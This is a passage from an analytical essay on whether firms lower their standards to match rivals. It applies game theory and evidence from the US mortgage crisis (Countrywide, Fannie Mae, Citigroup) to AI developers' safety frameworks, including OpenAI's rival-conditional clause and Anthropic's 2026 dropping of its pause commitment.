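| Lender loosens | 1,356 | 904 |

Loosening pays better in both columns, so both lenders loosen and earn $904 million each when they could have earned $1 billion.

The incentives change if the lenders bear more of their losses. If each bears half, a lender that loosens alone earns $780 million, less than the $1 billion it would earn if both kept the standard. If its rival has loosened, it earns $520 million by loosening too and $500 million by keeping its standard. So each lender does best by doing whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. On these figures, the lenders are in a prisoner's dilemma if their share of the loss is below about 0.35 and in a stag hunt if it is between 0.35 and 0.52. Above that, each keeps its standard whatever the other does.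 Reassuring each firm about the other may be enough to preserve the standard in a stag hunt, but it makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that is sure of its rival's restraint still gains by loosening.

A lender that bears the whole loss on its loans may still lower its standards. The banks in Rungcharoenkitkul's model lend only their own money and are not short-sighted. Risky borrowers want larger loans, so a bank can keep them away by offering only small ones. When a rival offers a lower rate, the bank has to cut its own and then make its loans even smaller to keep risky borrowers out. If borrowers can switch banks easily enough, both banks may give up screening where a single bank would have continued. Under the matching condition, too, a lender with s = 1 would still match if it would lose more than 96 percent of its business by abstaining.

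Firms usually compete repeatedly, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, lets each reward or punish what the other did earlier. Suppose each lender keeps its standard as long as the other does, and loosens for good if the other loosens once. With the profits in the table, a lender that loosens first gains $356 million in the first year and loses $96 million in every later year. Loosening first doesn't pay if the lender values a dollar of next year's profit at 79 cents or more today. If its rival takes two years to notice, that threshold rises to 89 cents. Restraint therefore depends on firms caring enough about future profits and noticing breaches quickly, neither of which requires the kind of phone call between bank heads that Prince thought could land him in jail.

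Restraint also depends on the competition having no known end. In a known last round, nobody can punish a breach afterwards, so both firms loosen their standards. Since they will loosen then anyway, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Lenders can expect to compete for decades. An AI developer that thinks the first company to build a much more capable system will win permanently has little reason to fear later retaliation, because it is close to a last round. The number of firms also matters, since a breach is harder to trace among many. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) begins its list of relevant factors with the number of competitors. The small number of frontier AI developers therefore makes restraint easier to sustain.

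Even under good conditions, repeated play makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If two firms each expect the other to loosen its standards, both will loosen theirs from the first round, and neither can gain by tightening alone. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* adds that there are often several ways to cooperate, which favour different players, and that players who can't agree on one may not cooperate at all. For example, an AI company with excellent security might want strict rules on protecting model weights, while another might prefer strict rules on monitoring users.

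Cooperation among firms can keep standards low until competition raises them. In Gorton and He's model, banks do best when they all charge high rates and don't test applicants. A bank that secretly tests can pick out the best borrowers and leave its rivals with the rest. When banks suspect this, they all begin testing, and people who could previously borrow are refused. A firm's claim that rivals forced it to loosen its standard therefore needs evidence that it preferred the stricter one.

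### A firm that loosens first

If a lender hears that its main rival will stop asking borrowers for pay slips in the spring, it may stop the autumn before to avoid losing brokers. This still counts as matching, even though the lender loosened first, because the definition includes responses to loosening that a firm expects from a rival. Excluding such cases would make the classification depend on which firm happened to act a few months sooner.

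If matching includes loosening in anticipation of rivals, it becomes hard to prove, because any firm that wants a lower standard can say it expected others to loosen first. Its rivals may then loosen in response, which would make the claim look correct. In a stag hunt, two firms that wanted to keep the standard could both loosen because of a rumour, and both would count as matching, with each taking the other's conduct as confirmation of the rumour.

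Evidence from before the change, such as internal forecasts of what rivals would do or a rival's own announcements, can help show whether a firm loosened its standard only because it expected rivals to do so. The firm's behaviour after a wrong forecast can also help. If a lender stopped asking for pay slips only because it expected others to stop, it should be willing to ask for them again once it finds that the others still do, at least if they promise to continue. If it would rather keep the customers it has gained, it probably loosened its standard to win them.

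A firm may also loosen its standards to keep a competitor out. In a model by the economist Petriconi, a bank that lowers its standards suffers more defaults but may deter others from entering its market. The bank is responding to competition, but it is matching its potential rivals only if it expects them to enter with lower standards of their own. If the deterrence works, they never enter, so nobody outside the bank can observe the rivals it was responding to.

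## Whether competition caused the decline in mortgage lending standards

Rivals' conduct explains a lender's looser standards only if the lender would otherwise have kept the stricter ones. Internal records from Countrywide, Fannie Mae, Washington Mutual and Citigroup give some idea of whether those companies would have kept theirs. Economists have also compared cities, postcodes and groups of loans where the pressure to loosen standards differed.

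### Countrywide's "supermarket"

Countrywide Financial was the biggest mortgage lender in the United States in the last years of the boom. In June 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged its former chief executive, president and finance chief with fraud. According to the SEC's *Angelo Mozilo, David Sambol, and Eric Sieracki* (2009), Countrywide widened its underwriting guidelines to match any product a competitor offered, which its staff called a "supermarket" strategy. Khuzami (2009), the agency's head of enforcement, said in *Statement at News Conference Announcing Fraud Charges Against Former Countrywide Executives* that Countrywide matched even lenders that dealt mainly in subprime loans, and did so even when the loan broke its own guidelines as then written. Countrywide's chief credit risk officer had warned that the strategy was turning those guidelines into a "composite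 of the riskiest products" offered by its rivals.

A lender that matches its rivals on these terms can end up with lower standards than any of them. Suppose one rival lends without a down payment but asks for tax returns. A second takes the borrower's word on income but wants 20 percent down, and a third accepts poor credit scores but requires both tax returns and 20 percent down. If a lender copies all three concessions and its staff combine them in one loan, they can lend the full price of a house to someone with poor credit and an unchecked income, which all three rivals would have refused to do. Khuzami alleged that Countrywide combined risks in this way. Any competitor with the same strategy would then have had to match Countrywide's combination.

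The SEC's fraud case against Countrywide's Angelo Mozilo never came to trial. He settled in 2010 without admitting wrongdoing, for a total of $67.5 million according to SEC Actions' *The Countrywide Settlement*. The alleged offence was misleading investors about the loans, although Time (2009) opened its report by asking when keeping up with the competition is illegal. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC suit accuses Mozilo of fraud* (2009) reported a defence lawyer's reply that the market understood Countrywide's underwriting standards well. That reply addresses the charge of concealment but not the claim that Countrywide matched its competitors.

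It is harder to say whether Countrywide would rather have kept its old standards. *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, says that Mozilo warned senior managers by email that one of their main products could bring "financial and reputational catastrophe". He told the head of Countrywide's bank to slow its growth if it couldn't find enough suitable loans, but the growth continued. So Mozilo, at least, saw some of the risk. But he had also announced a goal of "market dominance", and Sambol described the company's strategy as making whatever loans it could sell. A company with those aims has reason to loosen its standards even if its rivals don't. So although Countrywide is good evidence that lenders copied one another's products, it is weaker evidence that they did so reluctantly.

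### Fannie Mae's choice in June 2005

Fannie Mae bought mortgages from lenders such as Countrywide, pooled them and guaranteed the resulting securities for a fee meant to cover the risk of default. Congress had chartered Fannie Mae and its smaller rival, Freddie Mac, but private shareholders owned both. Lenders that wanted to sell to either company had to follow its rules, and for decades those rules were the closest thing the country had to a common underwriting standard.

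In 2004 lenders found another large outlet for their loans. Robert Levin (2010), Fannie Mae's former chief business officer, testified that mortgage securities issued by private banks overtook Fannie Mae's in dollar volume that year. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Countrywide loosened its lending criteria and Fannie Mae would not buy the new loans. Countrywide then sold Fannie Mae a smaller share of its business in each of the next two years, the commission found. Daniel Mudd, who ran Fannie Mae from late 2004 until 2008, recalled its market share falling from the mid-50s to the mid-to-high 20s in percentage terms, according to a summary of his interview with the commission (Morain 2010, *Memorandum for the Record*).

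In June 2005 Thomas Lund, who ran Fannie Mae's single-family mortgage business, told senior colleagues that they faced "two stark choices". They could stay the course or "meet the market where the market is". Staying the course would protect the company's capital and the quality of its loans, but it would also mean lower volumes and earnings, a further loss of market share and worse relations with key customers. Lund also saw risks in meeting the market. He listed growing concern about housing bubbles and "aggressive risk layering" among the changes in the market, and said that Fannie Mae was unfamiliar with these risks and might not earn enough for bearing them.

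Lund was weighing the cost of abstaining against the cost of following, which is the comparison in the matching condition, though without figures for either. The sequence also fits, because rivals had loosened their standards and taken business from Fannie Mae before it responded. Lund had warned colleagues about a housing bubble, so an expectation that prices would keep rising was not his reason for proposing looser standards.

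Lund said Fannie Mae's board chose to stay the course for the time being while preparing to compete. Internal reports show that by September the company was already buying more of the riskier loans, and the board later approved a plan to "increase our penetration into subprime". Citibank had told the board that staying the course was not an option. Citibank was not a neutral adviser, because it was the second-largest seller of mortgages to Fannie Mae. Over the next two years it more than tripled its sales of interest-only loans to the company.

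Lenders commonly told Mudd that Fannie Mae had to buy a wider range of loans to keep their business, according to Morain's summary of his account. He didn't think they needed to spell out the threat, since they had so many other buyers. Large lenders had also started making Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bid against each other. But Mudd's managers had asked whether Fannie Mae was losing loans because it was expensive and difficult to deal with, or because they were bad loans that it should be glad to lose. They concluded that both reasons played a part.

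Competition also affected how much Fannie Mae charged for risk. Mudd said that the company charged higher fees on the new loans and bought extra insurance against default. But Mark Winer, whose group built the models behind the fees, warned that the fees on alt-A loans were too low for the risk. Fannie Mae's regulator later concluded that the company had undercharged to gain market share and compete with Wall Street and Freddie Mac. Winer recalled Levin asking him, "Can you show me why you think you're right and everyone else is wrong?" If Levin meant the question sincerely, he was treating rivals' prices as information about risk. Competition would then have made the loans look safer to him as well as costlier to refuse, and the company's records don't show how much each effect mattered.

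In 2007 Fannie Mae could have tightened its standards again. House prices were falling and private buyers were beginning to leave the market, so it no longer had to match them. But Lund told the board in April that the disruption was an opportunity to regain market share. The company's plan that June included "moving deeper into the credit pool", and it bought more high-risk loans that year. If Fannie Mae had loosened its standards only because its rivals forced it to, it would have tightened them at that point. Pressure to match rivals therefore explains why it entered the riskier market in 2005 much better than why it stayed.

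### Washington Mutual, Citigroup and New Century

Washington Mutual, the country's largest savings bank, failed in September 2008. Senators Carl Levin and Tom Coburn made it the main case study of high-risk lending in their subcommittee's 2011 report on the crisis. The bank's signature product was the option ARM, an adjustable-rate mortgage that lets the borrower choose how much to pay each month. The smallest payment doesn't cover the interest, and the lender adds the shortfall to the debt.

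Suppose a family borrows $400,000 at 7 percent and pays $1,300 a month. Interest is about $2,330 a month, so the debt grows by more than $1,000 a month. Countrywide let borrowers do this until they owed 115 percent of the original loan, which this family would reach in a little over four years. The family would then have to repay $460,000 over the remaining 26 years, at about $3,200 a month.

Washington Mutual's records contain little about rivals. Senate investigators found a study the bank had done on how to sell more option ARMs, which it called "our most profitable mortgage loan". Few customers were asking for them, according to the bank's focus group, and many of the people selling them thought they were bad for customers. The bank concluded that the best way to sell the loan was to show people how much lower their monthly payment would be. Option ARMs then grew to more than half of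 its lending. The bank later planned to pay staff in ways that supported "higher margin products", including subprime loans.

Washington Mutual had to persuade borrowers to take option ARMs, which suggests that it wanted the profit margin on them. If it had been losing borrowers to other lenders' option ARMs, those borrowers would have been asking for the loans. Competition may have influenced the terms, since Washington Mutual and Countrywide both offered lower starting rates and earlier payment increases than Golden West, the California savings bank that had long specialised in the product. But the two banks could also have chosen similar terms because they were seeking the same profit.

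There is much more direct evidence of matching at Citigroup. Richard Bowen, the banker who had warned its executives about mortgage quality, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission about a decision on loans for which nobody checked the borrower's income. He recalled colleagues saying they were "going to have to hold our nose" and start buying the loans "if we want to stay in business". This is one man's memory, but it concerns mortgages, unlike Prince's remark about dancing, and it describes people loosening a standard they would have preferred to keep.

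At New Century, a large subprime lender, the pressure came mostly from investors, and a lender with no competitors would have had nearly as much reason to meet their demand. The company increasingly made "piggyback" loans, in which a second mortgage replaces some or all of the down payment. Its managers learned that borrowers with these loans were four times as likely as others to have fallen seriously behind. They then made many more of them, because Wall Street buyers wanted loans and lenders had so far lent little to people without savings. Patricia Lindsay, a former fraud specialist at New Century, said that at one point the company had sold its loans three months before making them.

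### What it cost to hold back

Wells Fargo refused to make option ARMs. John Stumpf, its chief executive, told the commission that the decision was hard at the time and that "we did lose revenue, and we did lose volume". He gave no figures, and the bank still made many other kinds of high-risk mortgage. Wells Fargo benefited from the decision in 2008. Countrywide had to sell itself to Bank of America and Washington Mutual collapsed, while Wells Fargo was strong enough to buy Wachovia, a larger bank that was close to failing. Wachovia had bought Golden West two years earlier, so Wells Fargo acquired a huge portfolio of option ARMs with the purchase.

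Golden West made its option ARMs carefully. It kept the loans instead of selling them, tested them against large falls in house prices, and for years had the lowest losses in the industry on that product. Because it bore the whole risk of its lending (s = 1 in the matching condition), its incentives were about as good as a lender's can be. But losses rose steeply after Wachovia took over and prices fell, which shows that a lender can have good incentives and still be badly wrong about the future.

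Fannie Mae's experience in 2004 and 2005 comes closest to showing how much business a company lost by not loosening its standards. Its market share fell by about half before it loosened them too, much like the hypothetical lender that stood to lose half its business. But Fannie Mae would have lost some share even if every private lender had stayed strict, because a refinancing boom was ending. Low interest rates had led many borrowers with good credit to refinance, and most of their loans met Fannie Mae's rules.

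Avoiding risky mortgages cost less for lenders in a protected niche. Hudson City Bancorp, a New Jersey savings bank that lent to borrowers with large down payments and kept the loans, grew through the boom and reported record profits in 2008. Investors could also avoid mortgage securities at little cost. Arnold Cattani, the chairman of Mission Bank in Bakersfield, California, asked his finance chief what would happen to the bank's mortgage securities if a borrower in Iowa defaulted. The finance chief couldn't say, so Cattani told him to sell them all, and the bank gave up some interest. By contrast, a subprime lender that stopped making subprime loans would have had no business left.

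Lund told investors in 2007 that conditions now favoured Fannie Mae because it had stayed away from subprime and other risky products, according to National Mortgage News' *Fannie Provides 10-K Target Dates*. Fannie Mae had bought fewer of these products than Wall Street had, and it had lost market share as a result. But it was increasing its purchases of them that year, and its losses led the government to take control in September 2008.

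### Comparisons across places and loans

The most direct test of whether lenders loosened standards in response to competitors is a study by Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, the final version of which was published in 2012. They used the records of home-loan applications that federal law requires lenders to file, covering tens of millions of applications across US metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2006. They measured standards by the share of applications that lenders refused, after allowing for local economic conditions. Refusal rates fell more where lending and house prices were growing faster and where lenders sold more of their loans. They also fell at established lenders when large new competitors entered the area. These patterns appeared in subprime lending, while refusal rates for ordinary mortgages mostly followed the applicants' circumstances and the local economy.

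The result on established lenders is consistent with lenders matching their rivals' standards, because it concerns how existing firms behaved once a rival arrived. It doesn't prove this, since new lenders choose where to go and may have picked cities where the established lenders were about to relax their standards anyway. The refusal rate is also a rough measure of standards, because it falls if brokers learn which applications a lender will accept and stop sending the others.

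*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and colleagues, 2010) examines how being able to sell a loan affects the lender's screening of borrowers. Securitizers bought loans much more readily if the borrower's credit score was at least 620. Borrowers who score 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, so their loans should perform about equally well if lenders screen both groups with the same care. Among subprime loans with limited proof of income, about twice as many loans from just above 620 were sold to investors as from just below it. The loans from just above 620 defaulted roughly 10 to 25 percent more often, even though those borrowers had slightly better scores. The paper concludes that lenders took less care with loans they expected to sell.

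Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, gave a different explanation for the jump. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told lenders to look harder at applicants below 620, and lenders adopted the rule for their own screening. On this view, applicants just below the line defaulted less because lenders had examined them more closely, whether or not anyone meant to sell the loans. Bubb and Kaufman found a jump in defaults at 620 even among loans for which the chance of sale did not change there, which considerably weakens the earlier result. Even if Keys and colleagues were right, their finding is about s, the share of the loss a lender expects to bear, rather than competition, because a lender with no rivals would also take less care with a loan it could sell.

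*The Consequences of Mortgage Credit Expansion* (Mian and Sufi, 2009) compared postcodes within the same county, to exclude the effects of anything that affected the whole county alike. Between 2002 and 2005, mortgage lending grew faster in postcodes that had many subprime borrowers in 1996 than in other postcodes in the same county, although incomes there grew more slowly. This was the only period in the eighteen years studied when lending grew faster where incomes grew more slowly. The pattern also held in cities with plenty of land to build on, where house prices had risen little, so borrowers and lenders there were not simply responding to a local price boom. Lending grew most where securitization had grown most. The study is strong evidence that lenders became more willing to lend, but it doesn't show whether they were responding to each other or all responding to the supply of money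 from investors.

Simkovic made the broadest case that competition lowered lending standards, focusing on competition among the securitizers who bought the loans. A buyer with few competitors can tell a lender to improve its loans or take them back, because the lender has few other places to sell them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had that power until the early 2000s. As investment banks and commercial banks entered the market and lenders merged into larger firms, a lender could sell loans that one buyer rejected to another, and securitizers competed for loans by accepting worse ones.

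Simkovic's evidence is mainly about timing. Federal bank examiners reported that standards tightened from 2000 to 2003 and loosened from 2004 to 2007. Subprime loans rose from 7 or 8 percent of new lending to between 18 and 20 percent over the same years. Private banks overtook Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in securitization in 2005, and the two companies, which still had the most market power, stayed more careful than the rest. He also points to two earlier collapses. Competing firms sold investors securities backed by western farm mortgages in the 1880s and by city mortgages in the 1920s, and each time the loans got worse until the market failed.

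Fannie Mae's records fit this account closely. Mudd's customers could press him because they had far more alternative buyers than before 2004. But house prices and foreign demand for safe-looking bonds rose along with the number of securitizers, and they could also have contributed to the national decline in standards. Simkovic doesn't claim competition was the only cause, and calls his own evidence "not definitive".

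### Government housing policy

Peter Wallison, a member of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, dissented from its report and blamed the government for the decline. He thought competition contributed, but that government housing policy had caused that competition. In 1992 Congress required Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy a share of their mortgages from households with low or moderate incomes. The housing department, HUD, set the targets and raised them repeatedly until they passed half of all purchases. Wallison argued that the two companies could reach such targets only by accepting weaker borrowers. HUD also controlled the Federal Housing Administration and drew in mortgage bankers, who he thought went along out of fear of regulation. All of these lenders, along with banks legally required to serve poorer districts, then had to compete for the same borrowers.

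Wallison's numbers came from Pinto, a former chief credit officer of Fannie Mae. In *High LTV, Subprime, and Alt-A Originations 1992-2007*, Pinto (2010) classed a loan as high-risk if the borrower's credit score was below 660, whatever the lender had called it. Fannie Mae's own reports partly supported this, showing serious arrears on 16 percent of its loans to people with scores below 620, 11 percent of its loans to people with scores from 620 to 659, and 18 percent of its interest-only loans. Using this broad definition, Wallison counted about 27 million subprime or otherwise risky mortgages by 2008, half of all mortgages in the country. Government bodies or companies under government mandates had bought or guaranteed most of these risky mortgages.

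Other evidence suggests that targets of this kind affected lending. *Did the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) Lead to Risky Lending?* (Agarwal, Benmelech, Bergman and colleagues, 2012) studied the law that makes banks serve poorer districts. Around the time of an official examination, banks lent about 5 percent more than banks in the same neighbourhood that weren't facing one, and those loans defaulted about 15 percent more often. Freddie Mac's chief executive, Richard Syron, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had fired his chief risk officer partly because the officer worried about relaxing standards to meet the company's public mission.

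Private firms loosened their standards first and went further, which is a problem for Wallison's argument. HUD's targets did not apply to New Century or the investment banks that bought its loans. At the end of 2008, about 6 percent of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's loans to borrowers with credit scores below 660 were in serious arrears, against about 28 percent of such loans in private securities. Pinto's category therefore combines loans that performed very differently. *Did Affordable Housing Legislation Contribute to the Subprime Securities Boom?* (Ghent, Hernández-Murillo and Owyang, 2015) compared loans on either side of the income limits that decided whether a mortgage counted towards a target. It found no extra subprime lending in California and Florida among the loans that counted. Securitizers also ruined their markets in the 1880s and 1920s, when there were no such targets.

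The commission's staff interviewed dozens of Fannie Mae employees and regulators about the riskier purchases, and all but two said that the targets were not the main motive. Fannie Mae would generally have met its overall targets without any subprime or alt-A securities, though they helped it meet some narrower targets.

The government's targets for Fannie Mae were connected to competition from private lenders. According to Levin, the new private products attracted many of the low-income borrowers Fannie Mae needed to meet its targets. If private lenders had stayed strict, many of those borrowers would have come to Fannie Mae with ordinary loans. The targets became harder to meet partly because private lenders had loosened their standards, so some of what looks like pressure from the government came from competition.

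### Bubbles abroad and belief in rising prices

Three other members of the commission, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, wrote a separate dissent. They pointed out that Britain, Spain, Australia, France and Ireland also had housing bubbles, some larger than the American one, and that several of these countries made little use of American-style securitization. American housing policy and Wall Street's competition for loans can't explain Irish house prices. The three favored an explanation that applied to all these countries, a worldwide supply of cheap credit from countries that saved more than they invested.

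This is a serious objection to any purely American account of the boom in prices. It is less damaging to an account of lending standards, because lenders can still check incomes when credit is cheap. Australia, for example, had a large boom but few defaults. Competition also influenced lending outside the United States. An official inquiry led by Peter Nyberg reported in 2011 that Ireland's other banks had followed Anglo Irish Bank into property lending after seeing its profits. Cheap credit may well have funded the booms everywhere, while each country's lenders and rules determined how far standards fell.

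Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, argued that neither bad incentives nor ignorance of the loans was needed to explain the crisis. Borrowers, lenders and investors all made choices that were reasonable if house prices kept rising. Their best exhibit is a forecast that analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers made in August 2005 for a typical pool of subprime loans:

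| House prices | Lehman's odds | Share of the pool lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Growth slows to 5% by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

Weighted by these odds, the expected loss is about 6 percent, which a subprime pool could absorb without harming the senior investors. If the analysts had given the last case a 50 percent chance and scaled the others down to fit, the expected loss would have been about 11 percent. They understood quite well how badly the loans would perform if prices fell, but they gave a fall of about 14 percent one chance in twenty. American house prices then fell by much more.

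*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined whether people who worked in securitization expected a crash, by comparing the home purchases and sales of 400 middle managers in the field with those of lawyers and of financial analysts who did not work on housing. Managers who knew that a crash was coming should have sold their homes, or at least put off buying. On average, the managers in the study did neither, and some groups of them increased their exposure to housing as prices rose. Most of them were therefore probably not knowingly selling bonds that were about to fail. But middle managers rarely decided which loans their banks would buy, and someone can think a mortgage reckless and still expect house prices to hold up.

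Adelino, Schoar and Severino (2016), in *Loan Originations and Defaults in the Mortgage Crisis*, disputed that credit had flowed mainly to the poor. They found that borrowing had grown at every level of income, and that middle-class and richer borrowers with good credit made up a much larger share of defaults in the crisis than before it. They thought a general belief in rising prices explained this better than a collapse of standards for marginal borrowers. Mian and Sufi replied in 2017 that many applicants had overstated their incomes, which made them look richer than they were. Neither reading rules out that lenders loosened their standards to match competitors. Washington Mutual's option ARMs went mostly to people with good credit scores who were buying expensive houses, so lenders could loosen standards for the middle class as well.

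More recent work gives beliefs a large role but has not settled the matter. In the model in *The Housing Boom and Bust* (Kaplan, Mitman and Violante 2020), changing expectations about house prices drove nearly the whole cycle, and looser credit alone had little effect on prices. *Do Credit Conditions Move House Prices?* (Greenwald and Guren 2021) traces such results to assumptions about how easily landlords buy and sell homes when credit changes, and estimates that easier credit accounts for 34 to 55 percent of the rise in house prices relative to rents. *The 2000s Housing Cycle with 2020 Hindsight* (Chodorow-Reich, Guren and McQuade 2024) finds that the cities with the largest booms and busts also had the strongest recoveries, and concludes that buyers there were right to expect prices to rise but far too optimistic about how fast.

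All three studies are about house prices and treat lending standards only as a possible cause. Optimism about prices undoubtedly made loose lending look safer, but it can't fully explain the behavior of a company like Fannie Mae, where the manager who laid out the choice was worried about a bubble, or of the established lenders that rejected fewer subprime applicants after a competitor entered their local market.

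### The part that matching played

The studies measure different things, so their results can't be combined to estimate what share of the decline competition caused. The order in which firms loosened their standards is more informative. Subprime lenders and the investment banks that bought their loans loosened early, and the reasons on record are investor demand, high margins and rising prices. Little evidence suggests that these firms wanted to keep the standards they gave up. Pressure to match competitors probably explains only a small part of their loosening.

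Competition explains much more of what happened from 2004 to 2006, when loose lending spread to firms that had been stricter. Citigroup joined in despite its misgivings, Countrywide matched whatever loans its rivals offered, and Fannie Mae, after losing about half its market share, gave up a standard that much of the market had once followed. If their rivals had stayed strict, Fannie Mae and Citigroup would probably have kept their old rules for longer. Countrywide might have loosened anyway, but by less.

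Even so, the market for loose loans did not depend on the firms that joined it late. Private securitization had overtaken Fannie Mae's before Lund presented his two choices, so investors were already buying many bad mortgages while Fannie Mae, the largest firm to hold out, was still doing so. If Fannie Mae had never followed, it would have been a smaller company with fewer bad loans in 2008, and New Century would still have found buyers for its loans. Matching competitors' looser standards made the decline wider and deeper, but it probably accounts for less than half of it.

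## Whether AI developers have loosened commitments in response to each other

Investigators of the mortgage crisis could read Fannie Mae's board papers and Countrywide's emails. The evidence about AI developers consists mainly of their published safety frameworks and their executives' comments on them, so private reasons are harder to establish. A company may make a conditional promise, stating in advance that it may lower its safeguards if a rival does. It may revise a rule that has proved unworkable. Or it may lower a safeguard because a rival already has, as Fannie Mae did in 2005. Clear cases of this last kind are hard to find in AI so far, but several developers have made conditional promises, and Anthropic has dropped a commitment largely because of what it expected rivals to do.

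### Promises with an exception for rivals

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund write in their GovAI analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that the company widened this exception in the policy's second version, which took effect in October 2024. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the policy to be binding.

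Google DeepMind also wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, the company may reduce the safeguards it requires in an area such as biological weapons if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, and it must also judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the clause as one of several improvements, while Fortune (2025) reported that it had drawn criticism.

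A clause like this loosens a framework as soon as the company adds it, because it allows something the company had ruled out. The safeguards stay the same until a rival acts and the company responds. If OpenAI uses the clause, the public acknowledgement it has promised would be the clearest evidence of matching a rival that any AI developer has given.

The order of these changes suggests that the companies may have copied one another. OpenAI cited Anthropic's policy as a parallel to its own reports on capabilities and safeguards, and said that Meta's framework had informed its choice of risks to track. But it did not name another company's exception as the model for its own, and each company could have come up with the idea independently. Even if one company did borrow a rival's wording, that would not show that it gave up a standard because the rival did.

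OpenAI has promised to keep its safeguards stricter than those of the rival it is responding to, which limits how far it can loosen them. Two companies that both keep this promise can't lead each other to weaken their safeguards, because each has to remain stricter than the other. A third company that has made no such promise can still lower the minimum for both of them.

The clause could also let reductions in safeguards add up if OpenAI compares itself with rivals one area at a time. Suppose one rival scores 3 out of 10 for protection against biological misuse and 9 for protection against hacking, while another scores 9 and 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 in both areas and still be stricter than the weaker rival in each, but its total of 8 would be below either rival's 12. Countrywide's guidelines became looser than any competitor's in much the same way. The condition about overall risk should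 prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

Other changes in the April 2025 framework were unrelated to rivals. For instance, OpenAI stopped tracking how persuasive its models were because it thought the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and other policies could deal with them. It also promised to halt development of any model with a "Critical" capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, so the promise could change before it took effect. The Preparedness Framework remains in use alongside OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to address its legal obligations.

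### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic still promised to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its rivals did. Stronger protections for more capable models, such as security that could stop state hackers from stealing a model's weights, became recommendations for the whole industry.

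Anthropic itself linked the change to its rivals, describing a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, it wrote, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. In a statement to Business Insider, cited by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

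Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. It said that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It also quoted a report by the research organisation RAND, which described the highest of RAND's security standards for model weights as "currently not possible".

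Williams and Freund report that when Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, explained the reasons for it, he emphasised how much effort the existing protections had taken, and that he thought sufficient regulation did not look likely. They also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy: Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

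Some explanations that can be mistaken for matching are easy to set aside. Anthropic did not claim that AI had turned out safer than it had feared, so shared optimism was not the cause. It also did not attribute the change to a government demand, though it complained that governments were acting slowly.

Honest revision is a more serious alternative, because Anthropic did have evidence from before the change. Its log of earlier changes includes a much simpler example from October 2024, when it extended the interval between full rounds of safety tests from three months to six (Anthropic, 2026). It had just finished one round three days late, and had found that the short interval forced its teams to spend time on testing that they could have spent improving their methods. These reasons had no obvious connection with rivals, and would have applied equally to a developer that had none.

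The 2026 revision is harder to explain this way. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to redraw thresholds but a weaker reason to drop a promise to pause. Until then, Anthropic had dealt with the ambiguity by applying the safeguards anyway, at what it called reasonable cost. A pause commitment also remains workable when a safeguard is impossible to build, since the commitment exists for the case in which safeguards aren't ready. A long pause would be expensive for any developer, but a developer without rivals could expect to keep its customers. A pause seemed unacceptable to Anthropic mainly because other companies would continue development.

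An appendix to the new policy helps to show whether Anthropic would have kept its commitment if its rivals had kept theirs. The company promises to delay development where necessary in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, meaning one that could greatly speed up top research teams. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic would match or exceed those competitors' protections. A firm in a stag hunt would make the same kind of promise, because it does best by keeping its standard when the others keep theirs.

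But these conditions are demanding. If Anthropic had four such competitors and each had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the condition, there would be only about a 41 percent chance that all four did. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they had, which may be hard to get. Williams and Freund point out that the company used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors lacked similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if the others do or if it has a clear lead. Under the new policy, Anthropic no longer keeps the stronger safeguards in place when it can't tell what its rivals are doing.

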